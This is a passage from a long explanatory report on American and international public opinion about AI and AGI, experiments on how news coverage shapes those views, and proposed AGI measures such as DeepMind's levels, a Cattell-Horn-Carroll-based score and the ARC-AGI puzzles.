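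It is much easier to worry about a threat that "could potentially" arise than to believe that everyone will certainly die. YouGov also counted 18% as not sure. But some of the increase is probably real. Concern had already risen from 37% in March 2025 to 45% in 2026 when YouGov asked the same question, and Quinnipiac's poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents. Readers learn very little from a headline that gives only one of these figures.

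Views about jobs are much more stable. In April 2026, 64% told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, 11% expected no effect, 7% expected more jobs and 18% were not sure. In May, CBS News (2026) reported on a similar question put to 2,064 adults, and the reported results included no "not sure" answer. The share expecting fewer jobs was nearly the same, at 65%, but the share expecting more jobs was more than twice as high, at 18%. It seems that people without an opinion, when they had to choose, split between "more jobs" and "no effect", while those who expected job losses already held that view.

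Annenberg tested how steady opinions are by comparing the same people's answers four months apart. The correlation would be 1 if everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else, and 0 if the second answers were unrelated to the first. It was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.66 for how often people used AI, which they only had to remember. General feelings about AI are therefore about as steady as people's reports of their own habits. Annenberg did not ask about AGI, and opinions that shift 30 points with a change of wording would probably be less steady.

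### Jobs, pace and control matter more than dates

News about AGI mostly concerns when it will arrive, but people who answer surveys have much firmer views on how fast AI should move and who should control it. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In the June YouGov poll, the figures were 65% and 1%. In October, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% saying "too fast" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The three pollsters asked somewhat different questions over eight months and got nearly the same answer, which is rare in this field.

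The polls disagree more about the gap between the parties. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, while the October poll found that about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. The parties may have moved apart as President Trump argued against slowing down, but the results could also differ because different pollsters ran the surveys.

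About eight in ten adults in the October poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half felt as strongly about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press, brought up "The Terminator" but worried mainly about a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate.

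Theusch's worry has become more common. In April 2025, 56% of people polled by Quinnipiac said AI would probably reduce job opportunities. In March 2026 the figure was 70%, and 81% among people born from 1997 to 2008. Employed people are less worried about their own jobs, though the share concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete still rose from 21% to 30%. In a 2026 YouGov poll of both employed and unemployed people, only 2% said they had lost a job, hours or pay to AI.

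Young people are the most familiar with AI, and they have turned against it fastest. Gallup (2026) reports that 47% of adults aged 18 to 29 believe AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. Among adults of all ages, Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% in September.

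Of the 13 areas of life Annenberg asked about, medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to have good effects than bad, by 57% to 16%. For jobs, 12% expected good effects and 58% bad, and for privacy, 6% and 69%. YouGov's 2026 respondents were most worried about deepfakes, which 63% found very concerning, compared with 18% for the end of the human race. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. About three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who are also the main source of AGI announcements.

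Wording also affects polls on stopping AI, which are among the most quoted. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll the same month that offered four choices, 47% preferred slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The Future of Life Institute had earlier found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. These results are less contradictory than they look, because people who would rather slow down can also say yes to a conditional pause when a pollster offers it alone. The common ground is a wish for slower development, which Hassabis and Amodei also expressed at Davos.

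The largest recent change in opinion was about local data centres. Between Annenberg's two survey rounds in 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Opposition to data centres seems to have grown because people could picture the buildings, while their view of AI's future stayed roughly the same.

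### Outside the United States and Europe

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of data on AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted from 21 March to 4 April 2025. Across these countries, 59% thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before, although 52% said these products made them nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected them to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years.

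Expectations about work vary even more. More than 60% of respondents in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, while 67% in the United States and 68% in Canada expected the opposite. Trust in government shows a similar pattern. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure in the survey, compared with 81% in Singapore and 54% worldwide. Optimism could fade in some countries. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year.

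Ipsos asked about AI products, not AGI. Its question about a profound change in daily life is only a rough substitute, since a good translation app could count as such a change. Online surveys in emerging economies also tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people. Stanford HAI warns of this in another international survey, whose Nigerian respondents were much more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Little research has measured whether people in Lagos or Jakarta expect human-level AI sooner than people in Ohio, even though executives describe AGI as something that will happen to everyone.

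### The gap between the public and AI experts

AI experts are far more hopeful than the public about most of the issues that worry the public. The comparison in the AI Index comes from Pew, which surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, from August to October, 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

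| Area | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 23% | 73% |
| The economy | 21% | 69% |
| Medical care | 44% | 84% |
| School education | 24% | 61% |
| Personal relationships | 7% | 22% |
| Elections | 9% | 11% |

The public and experts were closer on the number of jobs, although 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected fewer. Pew counted as an expert anyone who had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024 and whose work related to AI. These people chose to spend their careers on AI, and some must work for the companies that sell it. Their knowledge is a reason to take seriously their forecasts of what AI will be able to do, but it gives them less of an advantage in predicting whether AI will be good for workers such as cashiers.

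European evidence is consistent with this. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of 71 scenarios. The experts thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave less weight to risks relative to benefits when judging a scenario overall, so the two groups would probably disagree about AI's value even if they agreed on the facts.

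The best comparison of expert and public expectations of AI progress comes from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which put the same questions to both groups. Their forecasts of AI's abilities agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts thought generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public said 10%. (The AI Index, which also reports these results, gives the experts' figure as 80% in its list of highlights but 18% in the chapter itself.) For 2040, experts' estimate of the chance that AI would be a transformative event in the history of technology was 30 percentage points higher than the public's.

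The public therefore expects AI to progress more slowly than experts do, and to do more harm. Anyone who presents AGI as imminent good news is making two claims that most people doubt. Because the public expects slow progress, fear of superhuman machines is also unlikely to be the source of most of its pessimism. People can dislike what AI does to jobs and privacy without believing that it will soon surpass human intelligence.

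The public was more accurate than the experts on one question in the panel, giving a higher probability to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. AI had helped to settle two of these problems, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, by November 2026. The public's forecast probably did not come from insight, because the same people expected much lower scores than the experts did on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics whose answers are already known, and an open Millennium problem is harder still. The experts knew how difficult these problems were, which led them to underestimate AI.

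## Whether news coverage changes what people believe

Surveys and experiments suggest that news coverage of AGI can change opinions, though usually by less than either critics of hype or people who warn about AI assume. The critics think excited reporting makes the public overrate AI, while those who warn about AI hope that reporting will make the public take the danger seriously. Both groups assume that readers come to believe roughly what they read.

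### Agenda setting, framing and cultivation

Agenda setting is the idea that the news influences which subjects people think are important. According to *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, more than 500 studies have found that topics in the news become important to the public, to varying degrees. Someone who reads about AGI every week may decide it is a major issue without believing it is near. To show agenda setting for AGI, researchers would have to count stories week by week, ask people repeatedly which issues matter to them, and find that coverage changes before the answers do.

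The order in which news coverage and public opinion change matters because one event can change both. News about AI and public awareness of it both grew quickly after ChatGPT's release. The release could have caused both increases, since millions of people were trying ChatGPT as well as reading about it, so the rise in awareness may not be the result of agenda setting, though it looks like it. Later AGI announcements had no such visible effect on awareness.

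Framing concerns how people think about a subject once it has their attention. For example, a report on a new AI model could begin with the diseases it might cure or the jobs it might replace. Researchers test framing by randomly assigning people to read different versions of an article, so that any later difference between the groups probably comes from what they read. They often check first that readers noticed the slant. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment on factory robots that work alongside people, in which readers rated positive and negative articles differently on every scale except "boring" to "interesting". Researchers have to measure opinions separately, because readers can notice that an article is gloomy without becoming gloomy about robots.

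Many experiments on AI news change the facts along with the emphasis. An article about human extinction makes different claims from one about medical research, so readers who change their minds may be responding to new information. Critics of hype often blame the wording of AI news, and testing that complaint requires two articles that make the same claims in different words.

Cultivation is a slower effect, in which long exposure to television or other media gradually shapes a person's picture of the world. AURA Lab's *Cultivation theory* describes the standard example of someone who watches hours of crime dramas and local news every night and overestimates how many people are involved in violence. For AGI, the equivalent might be a lifetime of films about rebellious machines, followed by several years of headlines about their arrival. Because researchers can hardly assign people at random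 to twenty years of television, they usually compare heavy and light viewers of similar age and education.

### Surveys of news and science fiction audiences

In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and described AGI as "almost absent" from the empirical work. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys, and only 12.4% used survey experiments, the kind best suited to showing cause and effect.

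Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence*, applied cultivation theory to AGI. They treated news and entertainment separately and described "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for the two. Cultivation researchers distinguish estimates of fact from attitudes. For AGI, an estimate might be an arrival date and an attitude might be hope or dread. If news and entertainment affect thoughts and feelings differently, a poll that asks only when AGI will arrive could miss much of their influence. But a correlation between people's media habits and their views of AGI does not show that the habits came first.

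Interviewing the same people twice helps with that problem. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues used a representative survey of 1,936 American adults from March 2020 and questioned 1,205 of them again that autumn. Both times, they asked whether people supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research and banning AI altogether, and combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4.

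People who followed technology news became more favourable to AI over the six months. Those who followed it nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than those who followed it less than a few times a month, after Brewer and colleagues allowed for politics, education, attitudes in March and other factors. For comparison, women moved 0.22 points less than men. Watching science fiction made no difference on its own, and neither did talking about technology with friends.

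Following technology news made essentially no difference to the attitudes of people who rarely watched science fiction or talked about technology, but it mattered more for others. Brewer and colleagues suggest that news, films and conversations reinforce one another, so that a reader who has seen a helpful robot on screen finds an optimistic article easier to accept. This is plausible, but adding these combinations to the analysis explained less than 1% more of the variation in people's attitudes.

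The survey also gives a reason to doubt that readers simply absorb the balance of the coverage. During those months, 55% of AI news used a "social progress" frame, presenting AI as a way to improve life, and 33% used a "Pandora's box" frame, presenting it as a danger out of control. But when respondents were asked in March what first came to mind about AI, 13% mentioned dangers, 11% science fiction and 9% progress. Regular followers of technology news were more likely than others to mention progress, and also more likely to mention danger. The news may have given them more to say about AI without pushing them towards one opinion.

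Even this study cannot show that the news changed anyone's mind. People who were becoming more interested in gadgets in the spring of 2020 would probably have read more technology news and warmed to AI anyway. The survey asked about technology news in general, which may have contained little about AI. More than a third of the people in the first round did not take part in the second, and 2020 was an unusual year for both news and attitudes to science.

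### What warnings do to readers

A common criticism of AI warnings is that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this argument in Scientific American in 2023. In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, most of them Americans, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about catastrophic risks, present harms, or benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in subject but not in style.

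The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from the control group's. "Clear" means the difference remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and a dash means they report no result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 people) | Study 2, May 2024 (3,000 people) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 people) |
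|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28, clear | – | +0.25, clear |
| AI can cause existential risks (1–10) | – | – | +0.31, not clear |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18, clear | – | +0.12, not clear |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14, not clear |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1–10) | – | +0.36, not clear | +0.07, not clear |
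| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42, just short of clear | +0.11, not clear |

The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. That worry fell by 0.42 points in the second study, the only result that supports the distraction argument, but the fall did not reappear in the larger third study. In the first study, the headlines made people more worried about immediate harms. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

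This is good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't replace other fears in readers' minds. It is weaker evidence against the critics, who are mainly concerned about what gets attention and money. A respondent can rate both risks highly, but a newspaper has limited space and a legislature has limited time. If a parliamentary committee spends its only AI hearing on extinction, it won't discuss bias, however much voters worry about it.

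Longer texts have also moved opinion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid 97 people to read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. The participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and had to pass a comprehension test. An earlier experiment by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that stressing AI's risks could change how people see it.

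Afterwards they had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. For the effect on society, the data fit a change about 147,000 times better than no change. That makes it almost certain the answers changed, but it doesn't mean they changed by a lot.

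Opinions on other questions moved much less. The evidence favoured little or no change in whether people thought AI would replace human workers. It was inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. That is surprising after several pages of warnings about catastrophe, though a group of 97 is small. The readers seem to have formed a worse impression of AI without clearly changing their expectations of what it will do.

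Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers, not with those of a group that had read something else. People who answer similar questions twice in an hour may also guess what the researchers expect. The questions about safety testing differed between the two rounds, so part of the change in those answers could come from the questions.

Live events may be more persuasive. In March 2026, 89 people attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. They estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment, and their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among people who knew little about the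 subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

An audience that starts at 50% is very different from the general public. The attendees chose to come, no comparison group attended a different event, and nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted a week. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts suggests that a message changes opinions most when people have not heard it before.

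### Changing the date of arrival

Executives' announcements usually differ in their dates, and one experiment varied the date that people read. In March 2024, Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to put people out of work, with a different date for each group: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The texts mentioned jobs ranging from software engineers to nurses. A fourth group read no forecast.

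UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) compared three groups who read forecasts with different timelines, the shortest ending in 2026. According to its abstract, shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. With the three groups combined, people who had read any forecast were more worried about technological unemployment than those who had not, but their views on policy were the same.

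In a spring 2024 survey, 2060 was the only forecast date that significantly raised worry by itself, and it was the furthest away. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that 2060 may have seemed more credible than an imminent upheaval. If so, the executives with the shortest timelines may be the least convincing. But this was one survey, taken when 2026 was less than two years away and AI was much weaker than it is now. People who have since watched a chatbot do part of their work might find a forecast for 2028 more believable.

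The policy result fits Zhang's earlier work. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarises three experiments she reported that year, in which telling people about workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. Together, the results suggest that alarming forecasts may not lead people to demand political action. Because Zhang worked on both projects, a similar result from an unconnected team would be more convincing.

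Menon and Zhang attributed their forecasts to experts, so their study doesn't show whether readers would react differently to the same date from Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, whose forecasts appear in many AGI stories. Readers might defer to an executive who can see unreleased models, or they might discount his forecast because he is selling them. Discounting seems more likely, since most Americans have little trust in the leaders of AI companies. An experiment could settle this by changing only the speaker. Researchers could also test whether it matters when a headline omits Amodei's "might" and "maybe". If readers ignore such words anyway, the careless reports from Davos did less damage than a comparison with the transcript suggests.

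### Whether human-sounding language matters

Many critics of AI coverage object to words that make software sound like a person. For example, they argue that calling a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination" implies that the program perceives things. Hou and colleagues considered the assumption that such words affect readers largely unexamined, so they designed their main experiment to test it.

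The researchers took ordinary explanatory articles about language models and recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, and edited each into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". They divided 718 people among the four resulting sets of articles. Each person read seven or eight pages and answered the same kinds of questions as the group that had read the warnings.

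When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the human-sounding and neutral versions on 12 of 13 measures. It was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will equal human teachers. This agrees with a 2024 study of trust in AI products, which found no overall effect of human-sounding descriptions. Bender, among the best-known critics of such language, co-wrote that study, so a wish to defend the industry is unlikely to explain its finding.

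Hou and colleagues acknowledge that words with no effect on someone who reads for about half an hour may still influence that person over ten years. Their participants were also English speakers in the United States who do online surveys for money. But critics who want to improve coverage would probably achieve more by checking a story's claims than by objecting to its verbs, since readers' opinions changed in response to the warnings but not the verbs.

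### Experience, jobs and trust

People also form opinions about AI by using it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* reports that American opinions of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, even though more people were using AI. If bad press were the main reason for Americans' pessimism, growing use might be expected to improve AI's reputation. The researchers suggest that the negativity is more than a passing panic about something new. They note that it matches the media's growing attention to AI's dangers, but say that research is still needed to test whether the coverage caused it.

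Worry about jobs is harder to explain by personal experience, because far more Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities than say they have lost work to it. Most of the worried people must therefore have got the idea from something other than losing work themselves. News reports, conversations with colleagues and announcements from employers are obvious candidates. But an office worker who has watched a chatbot write a good report in a minute can see what it could mean for her job without reading the news.

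Trust also influences how people respond to AI. Biały and colleagues report that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems, so a patient who trusts a hospital may accept its diagnostic software without knowing how it works. In the 2020 survey, people more willing to defer to scientists became more favourable to AI over the following months. The difference between the least and most deferential was about half a point, larger than the difference between people who rarely followed technology news and those who followed it almost daily. The same article about AGI can therefore reassure one reader and alarm another, depending on their existing opinion of the people it quotes.

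### Whether repetition persuades people

The small effects in these experiments don't prove that years of coverage have had a small effect. Each experiment measures the effect of one more text on people who have already read many. By 2024 most Americans had probably heard that AI might take jobs, so even a control group that read nothing about it during the survey already knew the basic message. Prior exposure could also explain why the newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates more than the experts did.

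Repeated coverage does not seem to have persuaded the public that AI will overtake people. Slightly fewer Americans expected this in 2026 than a year earlier, but more worried that AI would end the human race. Perhaps warnings persuaded people while triumphant announcements did not. They may also have been reacting to news of cyberattacks or to something unrelated to AGI.

People may also be tiring of news about AI. The share who have heard a lot about it has almost stopped rising, which could mean that people are bored or that nearly everyone who might take an interest already has. To tell which, researchers would need to know whether people still click on AGI stories and finish them, which opinion polls don't measure.

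There is a little evidence that alarming coverage reduces trust. Dobber, Hameleers and colleagues showed some of 658 Dutch participants an alarmist article about the use of generative AI for disinformation. They expected the article to make readers unsure of what was true and lead them to seek reliable information from professional journalism. Readers became less trusting, but not less certain. Hou and colleagues' readers similarly lost confidence in safety testing. If alarming stories weaken trust in the people and institutions that could check AI companies' claims, the public may find the next AGI announcement harder to judge.

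How long any of these effects last is uncertain. A review of earlier studies, which the Chilean researchers cite, concluded that framing effects persist beyond the first exposure and may influence later decisions. But those studies covered many kinds of news, and researchers in these AI experiments did not follow readers through several rounds of AGI claims. *The hype effect*, a preprint, describes an experiment that could be extended to do this. Its 622 American participants each watched one of ten news videos about self-driving cars or finance, with different amounts of exaggeration, and then rated the credibility of the scientists and journalists. Researchers could show such videos to the same people every month for a year and let some of the predictions fail along the way. The ratings would show whether people eventually stop believing the scientists, the journalists or both.

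## Whether an agreed test could settle the question

Researchers have proposed several precise definitions of AGI with tests attached, and companies and forecasters have needed their own for contracts and bets. Such a definition should end the debate if people keep arguing because the word is vague, but none has so far, for reasons that differ from one definition to the next.

### Google DeepMind's levels

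A 2023 paper by Shane Legg and his colleagues replaces the yes-or-no question with a grid that grades a system by its range and skill. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the six-level grid, with examples that date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | – |
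| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

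The grid lets people agree that chatbots are general while denying that they have reached human level. But Legg and his colleagues did not supply a list of tasks, so nobody can calculate a system's level. A model that is better than any mathematician at proving theorems but worse than most adults at learning on the job could be placed almost anywhere in the last column, depending on how many tasks of each kind are on the list.

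Readers have disagreed even about how the original grid classified the systems of 2023. The grid lists ChatGPT under "Emerging AGI", but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the same paper as arguing that systems at the time were competent narrow AI and had not reached any level of real AGI.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers' follow-up to the levels, attributes the difficulty of communicating progress to a lack of empirical grounding. It proposes a list of human mental abilities that an AGI should match. Another group had published a similar list, with points for each ability, seven months earlier.

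### A score based on human intelligence tests

That list came from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who calls language models flawed imitators, and Eric Schmidt, who expects AGI to solve climate change. People with opposite views of AI can evidently agree on a definition.

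The score draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many mental tests and working out statistically which results rise and fall together. The result was a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, a handful of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and adapted tests of the narrow abilities for machines. Each broad ability counts for 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

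| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
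| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each row is a sum of smaller scores. For on-the-spot reasoning, a model can earn 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction (finding a rule from examples), 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 earned 7 of these 10 points, missing 2 for induction and the 1 for adaptation. The adaptation point comes from tasks such as the Wisconsin card-sorting test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and learns only whether each choice was right.

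### How the total changes with the rules

GPT-5's total of 57 depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The next table recalculates both totals from the same results under different rules.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count 20% each, and the other seven share 40% | 41% | 74% |
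| Long-term memory storage counts 20%, and the other nine share 80% | 24% | 51% |
| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Weakest ability decides | 0% | 0% |

The second rule favours what language models learn from text, and it makes GPT-5 look three-quarters of the way to AGI. If the weakest ability determines the score, GPT-5 has made no progress towards AGI, because it scored zero for storing new memories. It had no record of a conversation when asked about it the next day.

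None of these changes alters the verdict that GPT-5 was not AGI. GPT-5 got full marks for only two abilities, so it can't reach 100% under any weighting that counts at least one of the other eight. The weights do affect how far away AGI seems, which is what most of the public argument is about.

An average also lets strengths hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total. They also warn that workarounds can hide such gaps. A model that can read an entire code library at once seems to remember it, but this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

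Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that punishes weak spots. He raises each result to a power *p*, averages them, and takes the *p*th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* pull the answer towards the weakest result. For a model that scores 100 on one ability and 25 on another, the answer is 62.5 when *p* is 1, 50 as *p* reaches 0, 40 when *p* is −1, and close to 25 for very large negative values. Fourati then averages over all the values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. (He starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point more than the current paper gives.)

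His principle is sensible, since an assistant that forgets everything is a poor substitute for a colleague, even if it is good at algebra. But his numbers depend heavily on how he treats a zero. When *p* is 0, a single zero should make the whole score zero, but Fourati gets 16% for GPT-5 because he replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for storage, the same formula would give 39%, so a slightly more generous grade on one ability could more than double the result.

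Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to GPT-5's score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test. The similarity was probably a coincidence. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on the same puzzles, but a model would need high marks for all ten abilities to reach 90% on Fourati's measure.

The total has spread more widely than the warnings about it. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) wrote in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that it suggests "we're already halfway to AGI". Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, also made a checkable forecast: a 50% chance that a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. To reach that threshold, a model can lose only 5 points in total, so it must get at least half marks for every ability.

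### Objections to the score

Human tests may not measure the same thing in machines. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so an examiner can learn a lot from a short vocabulary test. A language model can have an enormous vocabulary and still fail at something every child can do. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this by testing dozens of narrow abilities separately, so they don't have to infer one from another. But a model might still pass a memory test by a method that wouldn't help it outside the test.

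A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, rather than someone with a college degree. A well-educated adult may have forgotten calculus, and few could answer the sample question about the role of Iran's Guardian Council. A machine could therefore match most well-educated adults and still fall short of AGI by this score.

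The definition is hard to apply in practice because it is a list of tasks with examples, not a program that produces a number, so people have to do the grading. Its authors expect different graders to reach different totals. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website and had not published a score for any of the models that people were calling AGI that year.

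### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test how quickly a system learns something new, an ability that a model can't imitate by memorizing text from the internet. The foundation that now runs the tests defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

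The puzzles are supposed to be easy for people and hard for machines, so the designers try them on people first. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the first version, and each puzzle was solved by at least one of them. For the second version, at least two members of the public had to solve each puzzle without training.

| Version | Task | Early AI scores | Latest AI scores |
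|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 20% for the contest winner, 2020 | Above 90% by July 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 24% for the contest winner and 37.6% for the best commercial model, December 2025 | 91.25% for the contest winner, December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Below 1% | 81.2% in the standard setup, 100% with the company's own memory tools, December 2026 |
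| ARC-AGI-4 (planned for early 2027) | Tasks that require new ideas | – | – |

Each new version followed rapid progress on the previous one. OpenAI's o3 model scored up to 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, and the second appeared three months later. By November 2025, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the company Poetiq was claiming to have effectively solved the first version. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says the test changed to games because the grid puzzles measured only "passive" intelligence, whereas an agent in a game has to explore and adapt.

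In ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games at the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the designers compare the number of actions an AI takes on each level with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. They then square the ratio, so trying everything until something works earns little credit. If the person needed 10 actions, an AI that took 20 would score 25%, and one that took 100 would score 1% rather than 10%.

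The best commercial model scored 0.37% when the test launched. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that models would max out the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 3 September.

### Disputes over the test conditions

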